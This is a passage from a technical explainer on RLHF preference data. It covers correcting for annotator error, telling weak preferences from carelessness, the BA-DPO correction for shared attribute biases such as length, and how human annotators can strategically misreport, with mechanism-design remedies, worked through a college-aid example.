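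The developer can then correct a group's win probability without removing anyone. If the group's members all err at the rate $e$ and the observed win probability is $p$, the error-free win probability is $(p-e)/(1-2e)$. For the pool in which "omit" wins 74% of comparisons and everyone errs 10% of the time, the correction gives the true figure of 80%. Estimates for whole groups are more reliable than scores for individuals, because with twenty repeated questions, a single annotator's contradiction rate has a standard error of about 9 points when the true rate is 18%.

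Annotators may contradict themselves because their preferences are weak, not only because they make errors. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who chooses one response over another in 75% of contexts, and argue that training on such a weak preference can be defensible. The formula would treat this annotator as having a firm preference and a 25% error rate. One way to tell weak preferences from carelessness is to check which pairs produce the contradictions. People with weak preferences should contradict themselves mainly on close pairs, while careless people do so on easy pairs too.

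Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend repeating items across sessions, varying the wording of equivalent items and randomising the order of presentation. Randomising the order matters most for detecting the simplest kind of carelessness, which is always clicking the left-hand response. An annotator who does this looks perfectly consistent if the responses stay in place, but contradicts themselves whenever the responses swap sides.

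### Biases that annotators share

Repeating questions can't detect a bias that an annotator applies every time, and comparing annotators can't detect one that they all share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long periods of stressful work could shift many annotators' judgements in the same direction, which agreement checks would miss. They have no data yet, but the possibility is a reason to spread repeated questions over different days and working conditions.

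Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, correct for biases towards an attribute that the developer names in advance, such as length. Let $\delta(a)$ be 1 if response $a$ has the attribute and 0 otherwise. Each annotator $k$ has a bias $\theta_k$, which is added to the reward of every response with the attribute:

$$P_k(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) + \theta_k\,\delta(a) - r(b) - \theta_k\,\delta(b)\big)$$

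Training estimates each annotator's bias together with the reward, and the assistant learns only from the reward. A comparison therefore affects the assistant less when the annotator's bias already explains the choice, and more when the annotator chose against that bias.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that annotators' choices determine how much more biased one annotator is than another, provided their comparisons overlap enough. The choices don't determine the average bias, because adding 1 to the reward of every long response and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias toward length leaves all the predictions unchanged. Nobody can tell from the data, then, whether long responses are better or annotators simply like length. The developer has to decide, either by keeping the default, where the assistant shows the attribute (here, length) as often as the starting model did, or by setting a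 target rate.

In one test, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures with gendered and racially coded names to responses, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured signature from an even split to 96%, and the correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift. In a second test, on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements from 227 real annotators, the correction removed about half of the extra length that DPO had added. Neither test showed a loss in judged quality. The planted biases had exactly the form the method assumes, which may explain why it worked better in the first test.

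The choice of attribute matters more than the estimation. A name at the end of a response has nothing to do with its quality, so removing its influence is easy to justify. If the college-aid company chose "mentions the grant" as the attribute, the method would treat both groups' preferences about aid as bias. By default, the assistant would then mention the grant as often as the starting model did, whatever its users wanted.

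### Annotators who misreport on purpose

An annotator who understands how a developer combines preferences may lie to change the result. Kim and colleagues cite 2025 work by Buening and colleagues as showing that conventional preference learning is vulnerable to strategic misreporting. The proportional policy of Kim and colleagues limits how much a group can gain by lying.

Robust rules can reward lying too, because they give most weight to whoever appears worst off. Suppose the college-aid company asks people directly how much they value each response and applies the max-min rule. If everyone is honest, both groups receive an average value of 0.67. If high-income people claim that the brief mention is worth only 0.5 to them instead of 0.8, the rule will stop choosing the full explanation and will omit the grant 9% of the time. Their true average value rises to 0.82, and that of low-income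 users falls to 0.55. But if they exaggerated further and claimed that the brief mention was worth nothing, the rule would omit the grant half the time and explain it in full the other half, and they would receive only 0.5, less than if they had been honest.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) borrows a solution from auction theory. Annotators report a probability for each answer instead of picking one, and each wants a combined result close to their own opinion and a low cost of taking part. Park and colleagues set the costs so that honest reporting is each annotator's best strategy, and prove that the combined result maximises total welfare in their model. To use this method, a developer would have to charge or pay annotators according to their reports, and know how annotators trade money against influence over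 the result.

Paid annotators who will never use the assistant have little reason to lie about their preferences to influence it. The risk is greater when a developer learns from its own users' ratings, since an organised group could coordinate its answers. Repeating questions won't expose this, because people who lie for a purpose can do so consistently. Developers can make coordination less effective by limiting how many comparisons each person contributes, assigning pairs at random, and taking group shares from a survey instead of from the ratings.

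Scoring annotators' reliability by agreement gives those in the minority a reason to misreport their preferences. If the college-aid company pays or retains annotators according to how often they match the majority, a low-income annotator does best by guessing what a high-income colleague would choose. The data would then show unanimous support for omitting the grant, and neither group weights nor a wider range of assumed group shares could recover the missing preference.
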